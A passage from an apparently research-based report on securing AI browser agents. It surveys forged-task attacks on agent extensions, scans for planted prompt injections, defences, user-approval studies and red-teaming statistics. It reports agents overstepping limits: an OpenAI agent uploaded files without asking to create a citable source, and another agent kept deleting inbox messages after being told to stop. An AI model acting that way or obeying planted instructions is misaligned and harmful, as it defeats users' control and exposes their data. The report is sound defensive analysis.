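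The vendors declined to coordinate with Trail of Bits on disclosure, so the firm withheld the product names, and outsiders can't check whether anyone has fixed these flaws. The firm also found that many AI browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. This lapse is ordinary, but more serious when an agent is present.

### When an attacker takes over a page's process

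*Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examines whether site isolation still confines an attacker to one site's data when an agent is running. It covers two open-source AI browsers and seven extensions that add AI features to Chrome.

Most of these products have the same structure. The user types a request in a panel, and a privileged background process receives it, consults the model and carries out the steps. Separate, untrusted processes display the web pages. Small scripts in those processes exchange messages with the background process so that it can read the pages and click on them. The background process therefore receives messages from both the panel and the untrusted processes, but the developers had assumed that any message containing a task came from the panel.

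An attacker who takes over a page's process can forge such a message. In the Nanobrowser extension, the attacker could put the task of going to Gmail in the forged message, and the agent would carry it out. The attacker no longer needs a second bug to escape the sandbox, because the agent already has permission to work on every site.

The researchers used forged tasks to make BrowserOS retrieve the abstract of a confidential paper from a test copy of HotCRP, a website where academics submit their work. With Nanobrowser, they read the user's chat history and sent a convincing phishing email from the user's Gmail account. Many of the products also stored chat histories, or access keys for a paid AI service, where a page's process could request them. One extension, WebPilot, resisted the forged tasks because it could only read and summarise particular pages, but the researchers still obtained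 stored data from it.

These attacks depend on a bug in the page-rendering process, and the demonstration used known bugs in an older version of Chromium. Lee and colleagues found that Chrome flaws that let an attacker run code in the rendering process were published about once every two months from 2023 to 2025. An AI browser that is months behind on updates, like some of those Trail of Bits examined, may still contain flaws that Google has already fixed in Chrome.

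BrowserOS fixed the problems Lee and colleagues reported, but then changed its design so that requests went through a small server on the user's computer. The researchers found that a hostile web page could send forged requests to that server too, and that the attack was now easier because it no longer required a bug in the page's process. The other developers had not responded when the paper went to press. The researchers chose open-source browsers because they could inspect the code, so the results don't show whether Comet or Chrome's auto browse has the same weakness.

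### Attacks outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone is attempting it. Several groups have searched the web for planted instructions and found mostly crude ones.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the broadest search for prompt injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They scanned 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Around 70% of these were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

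Site operators themselves had placed four-fifths of the injections in the archive. The most common wording told any AI reading the page to return random numbers, apparently to confuse systems that copy websites. Others were meant to detect bots, protect content or promote a business.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. A browser maker can therefore reduce the risk from crude attacks by keeping a page's structure when passing it to the model.

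These figures are far below the 60% or more that Wang and colleagues measured on Comet and Atlas, but the two studies tested different attacks. The instructions found on the open web were mostly short stock phrases, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases, and were not written for a particular user or task. The SOPBench attacks were tailored to the page, the user's task and the data to be stolen. A determined attacker could therefore expect the higher rate, while the lower figures describe the attacks people have written so far.

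Google searched the same archive and also found pranks, attempts to influence search results and messages telling AI agents to stay away. It found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a small base. Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated.

There are some signs of real criminal intent. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The page used invisible text, disguised letters and code that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 counted 22 such techniques across the cases it studied. It doesn't know of any confirmed success against a working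 ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by another security company, Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search rankings so agents would find them.

Researchers keep finding attacks that work on current products. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that Zenity Labs, a security company, had hijacked the agents in Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Edge at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, and that some vendors declined to patch the flaw. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the published studies. If it is accurate, Zenity demonstrated the working injections that were missing from the University of Washington's tests of Chrome, Claude and Comet.

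There is good evidence that people plant instructions for AI systems, but little evidence that anyone has yet lost money or data to an attack on an AI browser. This may be partly because the researchers searched Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. An attacker who wants to read one person's email would send that person a message containing planted instructions, which no scan of the public web would find.

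### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

Some failures involve no attacker. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models had acted without authorisation or evaded oversight. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes one of the first six, in which an agent needed a source it could cite from its browser and uploaded files to the internet to create one, without asking the user. OpenAI had found all six during training or evaluation. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical and took months to discover or disclose them.

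OpenAI chose which cases to publish and how to describe them, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents do such things. But they reveal a problem that better defences against prompt injection wouldn't fix. In the upload case, there was no hostile text for a filter to catch. The same-origin policy wouldn't have helped either, because it lets a user upload files to any site, and a browser that treats the agent as the user will let the agent do the same. The missing safeguard was a check that the user had agreed to this upload.

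Browsers have traditionally asked for users' agreement through permission prompts, but an agent that asks before every step soon becomes tiresome. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people missed warnings or approved them out of habit. Relying on more confirmations therefore makes each one less effective as a safeguard.

### What the old protections took for granted

Most of these protections still work as designed. They fall short because each relies on an assumption about how people and websites behave that doesn't hold for agents.

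| Protection | What it assumes | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | Scripts are the only thing that moves data between sites without the user's decision | The agent reads one site and types into another |
| Cross-origin resource sharing | The site that holds the data decides which other sites may read it | The agent opens the page as the signed-in user, so the site never gets to decide |
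| Content security policy | Hostile content has to run as a script to do harm | An ordinary sentence can direct the agent |
| Sandboxing and site isolation | An attacker who takes over one page's process reaches only that site | In the products Lee and colleagues studied, that process could send the agent tasks or read its stored data |
| Login cookies and forgery checks | A request made through the site's own pages reflects what the user wants | The agent uses the real pages and the real login, whoever wrote its instructions |
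| Certificates | A user who has reached the genuine site is safe from impostors | A stranger's message on the genuine site can carry the attack |
| Permission prompts | A person reads the question and understands it | Agents need many more approvals, and people stop reading them |
| Automatic updates | A fix reaches users soon after a flaw becomes known | Some AI browsers install Chromium's fixes weeks or months late, and no update has yet made models immune to prompt injection |

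## What would a security standard for agents have to require?

The same-origin policy is easy to test because two addresses either match or they don't. Ideally, a standard for agents would consist of requirements like that, which an outsider can check and a maker can hardly dispute. But no one knows how to guarantee what users most want, an agent that ignores hostile instructions, so for now that is only a goal. Several recent defences instead limit what an agent can do once an attacker has fooled it.

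### Tracking where data came from

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, applies the same-origin policy to the text an agent types. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which saved items the new text draws on. The new text gets the labels of all those items.
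3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up that names the origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

Suppose a user has ordered headphones and asks an agent whether another shop sells them for less. She then asks it to answer a question on a forum, where an attacker has planted an instruction to include the details of her latest order. Once the agent has drafted its answer, the database contains three items:

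| Text | Where it came from | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones, £89, deliver to 12 Mill Lane | The user's order page | shop.example |
| Headphones, £79 | Another shop's page | store.example |
| "I paid £89, £10 too much, and they're coming to 12 Mill Lane" | The agent, drawing on both pages | shop.example, store.example |

The agent now tries to post its answer on forum.example. Neither of the answer's labels matches that site, so SOPGuard pauses and asks the user. If the agent had written only "I like mine", the text would have no labels and SOPGuard would let it through.

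The violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00, with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra calls to the model cost money. The browser completed ordinary tasks about as well as before.

The zero depends on not counting transfers that the user approves, which the researchers treat as the user's own decision, like copying and pasting. The result shows that SOPGuard detected the leaks in time to ask the user, but not that people would refuse them. Someone who has just sent the agent to these sites may not be suspicious of a pop-up that names them.

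The second step also relies on the model's judgement, which an attacker can target. A planted instruction could persuade the model that the text came only from the attacker's page, and then the labels would match. When the researchers tried this on 100 cases, hand-written attacks hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically optimised ones raised it slightly. They also measured how well models trace text, on a scale where 1 means that every label is right. With pages from up to ten origins, GPT-5.4 averaged at least 0.955. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse, so a maker could weaken the protection by choosing a cheaper model.

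A standard could avoid this reliance on the model by requiring software to label new text with every origin the agent has visited. Wang and colleagues rejected that rule because, although it is exact, an agent that had visited several sites would trigger a warning almost every time it typed.

The benchmark also covers only text that the agent writes into pages. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, the agent leaked a user's name by opening a web address that contained it. A requirement would have to cover web addresses, uploads and any other way data can leave.

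Requiring a filter that detects planted instructions would be simpler, but a maker could meet that requirement and still leave users badly protected. Wang and colleagues tested five such filters on contaminated and clean pages, and none had both a low miss rate and a low false alarm rate. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages. Filters may still be useful as an extra layer.

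### Limiting which sites the agent can use

Google's design for Chrome tries to keep the agent away from unrelated sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal before Chrome carries it out. The planning model reads web pages, so a hostile page can mislead it, but the critic receives only a description of the action. If a user asked the agent to buy a T-shirt and a review on the shopping page contained an instruction to open the user's email, the critic should reject the visit to the email site because it doesn't help with the purchase. The planning model then has to try something else, and after repeated rejections it can hand control back to the user.

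The critic doesn't read the page, so text on the page can't directly influence it. But it judges actions with less information than the planner has, and a misled planner may propose actions that look reasonable. Parker gives no figures for how many harmful actions the critic stops or how many useful ones it blocks.

Chrome's design also gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from both sets, but it can click and type only on pages from the second. A separate component that isn't exposed to web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. Chrome hides everything else from the model, including unrelated advertisements in frames. Chrome opens a web address that the model composed itself only if it is a known public address, which should prevent the kind of leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

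In the headphones example, these sets would keep the agent out of the user's bank and email accounts. They might not stop the leak to the forum, because if the user made both requests at once, the task would require all three sites. SOPGuard would catch that leak, but it doesn't restrict what the agent reads, so a standard would have reason to require both kinds of protection.

An assessor would need to test the product itself, since a maker may publish a design before building all of it. Chrome's first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the origins on which the agent may act. About two months after Parker's article, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites.

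### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads emails and web pages and extracts the facts the plan needs, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

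Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest invoice in her inbox to her accountant. Hostile text in the invoice can't add a step that sends it to someone else, because the agent made its plan before reading the invoice. The text could still supply a false address or amount, so the software checks where each value came from before it acts.

CaMeL uses information-flow control, an older method in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. A simple version labels data private or public and blocks private data from public destinations. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) notes that designs with separate models are hard to keep flexible during a task. This is a serious limitation on the web, where an agent often can't detect which buttons a site has until it loads the page. CaMeL and FIDES, another information-flow design, also apply the same policy to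 every user.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 designs that let users set permissions for agents. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary code or the user instead of a model. Each design had at least one of these, but none had all three, and none came with a proof that its enforcement works correctly. A committee writing a standard therefore has no finished design to copy.

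Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, proposed another approach in October. A browser knows that a link can open a page and that a button can submit a form, while a paragraph of text can do neither, whatever it tells the reader. Iqbal's system, INTACT, applies this knowledge to the agent:

1. It records which company's script created or changed each element of the page.
2. It shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the steps chosen so far, but none of the text from other elements.
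3. Ordinary code carries out a step only if the element supports it, and asks the user before acting on anything that came from a third party.

Iqbal built a page that compares quotes from four insurers and asked each agent to open Insurer A's. Insurer B's entry contained an instruction for AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead. An agent that read the whole page at once followed that instruction. INTACT processed the hostile text on its own, where there was nothing to click, and opened Insurer A's quote.

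INTACT's first step also closes a gap in Chrome's origin sets. When an advertiser's script writes directly into a shop's page, the browser assigns the added content the shop's origin. Iqbal found that the browser's normal rules missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed on the home pages of 1,270 websites. A rule that hides unrelated frames would leave this content visible to the agent.

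Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, using a model told to obey any instruction it read. The attacks succeeded on 73.1% of pages when the model saw the whole page and on 12.8% with INTACT. In those remaining cases, the attack could only make INTACT ask for the user's consent.

The protection made planning about 34 times slower, with a median of 83 seconds per task instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. The median cost per task rose from about a fifth of a cent to just under half a cent. INTACT also can't compare two prices on a page, because the model never receives both at once. An AI judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% for ordinary planning. No one carried out the plans to see whether they worked.

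INTACT also trusts whatever the site delivers. A hostile direct message like the one Trail of Bits sent on Instagram might arrive through the site's own code and so count as the site's content. The message still couldn't direct the agent to click elsewhere on the page, but INTACT would let the agent follow a link in the message without asking the user.

Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, would accept a bigger loss of function. He founded a company that makes a browser agent and, after a year of operating it, argues that code should set the safety limits, because even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can reach someone's bank and email. He concludes that developers should build specialised tools instead of agents that can browse anything. A standard could allow for this by setting lighter requirements for agents that work on a few named sites.

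### How much confirmations protect people

All of these browser defences sometimes fall back on asking the user. According to Parker, Chrome asks before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Chrome also tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message, but it can miss these actions because it has to recognise them on pages that may be new to it.

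*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people refuse actions they didn't ask for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse each action. For the second group, an AI model decided which actions needed approval. People in the third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

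| Who decided when to ask | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one: the agent always asked | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Letting people write their own rules didn't help, mainly because they put off the decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a maker's survey showing that users are satisfied would be poor evidence that its agent's confirmation prompts work.

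The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were harmless. Most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and might well have welcomed it. But about a third of those who saw every prompt also let the agent read private messages. Yan didn't test attacks, in which the prompt might describe something much worse or be deliberately misleading.

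Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with more dangerous actions. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked it in 89% of cases. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

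Anthropic's automated check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with the check, and the testers weren't risking their own files, but the gap is still large. An approval button is clearly a weak safeguard for coding agents, and Yan's results make it doubtful that ordinary users of AI browsers would do much better.

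Part of the problem is what approval prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 cases to users who had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that didn't explain the effect of the action played a part in 31 cases, including some of the 80. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not the harmful code inside the script. Similarly, a browser prompt that reads only "Click Continue?" would not explain what the click does.

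People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, so this doesn't prove that reviewing plans is a better safeguard. But it is a reason to ask users to approve a whole task once instead of every click. INTACT would have shown no prompts on 979 of its 1,091 ordinary tasks, so security doesn't have to require frequent prompts.

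Another possibility is to predict what users would choose. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about sharing data with agents and used their answers to design a preliminary prediction model. But a system trained on real approvals could also learn to repeat careless ones.

For the most serious actions, a standard could require the user to take the last step. Chrome's agent already stops on some payment pages and leaves the user to press the button. The user has to look at the shop's own page to do that, though none of these studies tested whether people notice more when they do.

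### Accounts, memory, records and a way to stop

A confirmation matters less if the agent can't do much harm. The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access it needs for its current task. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can type a request to let the agent see July's calendar, and software converts it into a formal permission that the user can check. If the agent needs something else, the system shows which permission is missing. The system works for agents that control a browser and for those that call online services directly. It requires some bookkeeping because two permissions can overlap, and removing one doesn't end the access if the other still covers it.

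Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 designs they surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. They also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most let users change permissions, but Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder within an existing session. A standard could easily include a test of whether users can withdraw access during a session.

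Signed-out or separate browser profiles offer stronger protection, because an attacker can't use a login that the agent doesn't have. OpenAI's cloud browser and the browser built into Claude Cowork both start this way. But many useful tasks need a login, and once the user signs in, the separation no longer protects that account. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, used a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found that it opened Gmail without approval, even though ChatGPT required approval for the same access elsewhere. A separate profile therefore still needs its own permissions, and its logins should expire when the task ends.

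Sandboxes are a similar safeguard for coding agents, which they isolate from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

An attack can persist in an agent's memory after a task ends. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* summarises a July 2026 study, *Bad Memory*, in which Gadgil, Alexander, Sunku and Roesner planted instructions in the files where agents keep notes between sessions. The instructions worked in both the current session and later ones, though how well they worked depended on the system, the model and the attacker's aim.

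Labels like SOPGuard's could be a partial remedy. If the agent stored each memory with its origin, a bank's telephone number taken from a phishing page would stay linked to that page, and the user could find and delete every memory that came from it. No one has yet measured how well this would work.

Users also need to be able to find out what an agent has done. In interviews and surveys for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action was allowed, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The paper recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions. Chrome's work log lists each step as the agent takes it.

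A log should also record who approved each action. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to ask for approval, but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. They checked the browser's developer console, where few users would look, and found that the software had marked the action as not needing approval. Detailed logs do create a privacy risk, since they record someone's messages, purchases and medical appointments.

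Websites need to know when they're dealing with an agent. Iqbal suggests that a site might treat an agent that reads a password field differently from one that reads a news article. An agent in a signed-in browser can now look like the user. If agents identified themselves in a way that sites could verify, a bank could refuse transfers by agents or ask the customer to confirm them by phone. Some sites would also use this to block competing agents, which gives agent makers a reason to resist.

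Finally, the user needs a way to stop the agent that works even when the agent doesn't follow instructions. Yan describes how an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. She had given both instructions in the chat, where nothing forced the model to follow them. A stop button should cut off the model's access to the browser. The button can't recall a message the agent has already sent, so it works best with a short delay before such actions take effect.

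### Wording the requirements

The table puts these ideas into sentences that a standard could adopt.

| Candidate requirement | Can a standard state it exactly? | Does it apply outside the browser? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends data to a site, the software must compare the data's origins with the site's and stop if any differ, unless the user approves. | The comparison, yes. Tracing reworded text takes judgement. | Yes, if the software also labels data from files and tools |
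| For each task, the software must limit the agent to a list of origins and hide all others from the model. | Yes, once there is a list. Choosing it takes judgement. | Yes, with lists of folders, accounts and tools |
| A component that doesn't read untrusted content must approve each action. | The separation, yes. The quality of its decisions is a goal. | Yes |
| The software must reject any action that a page element doesn't support, and ask before acting on third-party content. | Yes | Only where the agent uses web pages |
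| The agent must start signed out and may use only the accounts the user chooses, until the task ends or the user withdraws access. | Yes | Yes |
| Before a payment, message or deletion, the software must show the user the amount, recipient or item in a window that the agent can't alter, and wait for approval. | The window, yes. Recognising the action may take judgement. | Yes |
| The software must store each memory with its source and let the user view and delete it. | Yes | Yes |
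| The software must log each action, what it affected, and whether a person or a program approved it. | Yes | Yes |
| The agent must identify itself to websites in a form they can verify. | Yes, once there is a common format | Yes, when it uses websites |
| The user must have a stop control that works without the model's cooperation. | Yes | Yes |
| The agent must not follow instructions in untrusted content. | No, this is a goal | Yes |

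The exact requirements mostly limit the damage from a successful attack. They would also help when there is no attacker, as with the OpenAI agent that uploaded files without asking. But a product could meet every one of them and still follow a planted instruction about half the time. The requirement in the last row covers that weakness, and a standard could make it more precise only by setting a test and a pass mark.

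Several requirements that are exact for a browser are less exact for other agents. Web standards define what a link or a form can do, and every page has an origin. A desktop or coding agent uses tools from many suppliers, often connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to find and call tools. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully cover what it does.

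Yan also built a program that used an AI model to sort such tools by their effects, so that one rule could cover, for example, everything that deletes data. In a simulation where a user banned one kind of action at a time, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. These were ordinary tools, and none was designed to deceive. A standard for agents outside the browser would first need a reliable way to establish what each tool can do, perhaps by making suppliers responsible for describing their tools accurately.

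## Can an agent's resistance to attack be tested well enough to certify it?

A certifier can test some candidate requirements by looking for a single forbidden event, such as data from one site appearing on another. Resistance to hostile instructions is a matter of degree, which makes it harder to certify.

### Two kinds of test

To check the rule about moving data between sites, a tester could put a made-up order number on a page at shop.example and give the agent tasks that also take it to forum.example. If the browser sends the number to the forum and the log contains no user approval, the product has broken the rule. This is a property check, so one violation is enough to fail and the test needs no pass mark.

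A statistical test measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The SOPBench violation rates were this kind of measurement. The result depends on the attacks as much as on the agent, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

A violation may still exist even if a property check finds none, so the tester should also examine the code that enforces the rule. In a stricter check, the tester assumes the attacker has already fooled the model, as in Iqbal's test of INTACT.

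*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models, adapting its methods to each defence's responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it. The task suited the code, because a program can search for a known secret much more easily than for private information that an agent has reworded.

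An agent that refused to do anything would pass both kinds of test, so a certifier also has to measure whether the product still works. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found that defences that suppressed attacks often made agents much worse at their tasks.

### What a success rate can prove

If an agent falls for 1% of attacks, its chance of resisting 100 independent attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt.

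| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can make a thousand attempts by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Showing that attacks rarely succeed takes many trials. If the true success rate were 1%, an agent would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. So after 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. By what statisticians call the rule of three, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about three million. If one attack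 succeeds, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the 0.1% bound.

All this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts make no difference, but neither is true of real attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Given the 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula predicts about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

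The model did better over many attempts than the formula predicted, probably because almost all attacks failed on some tasks but quickly succeeded on others. An average hides such differences. An agent that always failed on one website in a hundred and never on the others would also have a 1% failure rate, but its users would have no protection on that website.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest body of public evidence on current kinds of attack against several makers' models comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a three-week public competition in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI companies took part in the project. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues,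 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model.

Participants controlled some of the text that the agent would read, such as part of an email or a web page. They had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without its final reply revealing the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. A successful attack makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing why. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

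Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off additional filters, so the rates apply to the models rather than to finished products.

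The success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could watch an attempt fail and not submit it, and they submitted only 67,634. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The paper uses all attempts, which makes sense for estimating an attacker's chances, but a standard would have to specify which to use.

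For each model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. A successful attack didn't always work again, because models vary in their replies, but reruns against the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. An attacker might therefore need about 200 attempts to find an attack that works on Opus 4.5, and then have roughly even odds of repeating it against the next user in the same situation.

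Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A laboratory that collected its attacks from weak models could therefore pass a stronger one without learning much about its resistance.

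Anthropic proposed the competition, and its model did best. Other makers of tested models advised on it. But participants saw the models under random names, so they are unlikely to have deliberately favoured any company's model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets.

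### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked good because their designers tested them only against a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, adapted its attacks to each of twelve defences, some with reported attack success rates of zero. The adapted attacks had success rates above 90%, according to the summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues broke all eight defences it examined, each more than half the time.

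The difference is smaller in some tests but still large enough to turn a pass into a fail. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small open model and by 11.5 percentage points on another model.

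A low score may also just mean that the attacks are out of date. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, a standard fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have seemed excellent on that model.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much either. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist injections, also reports tests with a program that tries to improve its attacks by learning from partial successes. In most cases the program had no partial successes to learn from. The paper therefore doesn't treat the failed attacks as evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers, and claims only that the method worked against fixed attacks. A certifier should be at least as careful, since a clean result can come from a weak attacker as well as a strong defence.

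A certifier may have trouble getting a strong attack program to test with. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that most researchers keep theirs private to prevent misuse. The one openly available program it identifies had very little success even against older models. The paper also found that more capable models were better at working together to develop attacks, so a product that passes this year may face a much stronger attacker next year.

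There is particularly little evidence about browsers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that earlier work did only limited testing of web agent defences against adaptive attackers. Its own tests use attackers who refine what the agent sees on the page for each defence separately, but the tests don't cover a compromised browser.

### The makers' own figures

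Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed results in September 2026. The table gives the main results from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards specific to injection | With additional safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in a browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts | 0% of attempts |
| Fable 5.1 operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% of attempts |
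| Fable 5.1 writing code, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% of attempts |
| The same coding scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% of attempts |
| Fable 5.1 against Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra against Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | Not reported | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

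The browser result looks the most reassuring. Anthropic ran the model in Claude Cowork with auto mode, which screens what the agent reads and checks what it is about to do, and all 1,100 attacks failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true attack success rate below about 0.3%. But there were ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common. Counting each scenario once gives a weaker bound of about 2.7%.

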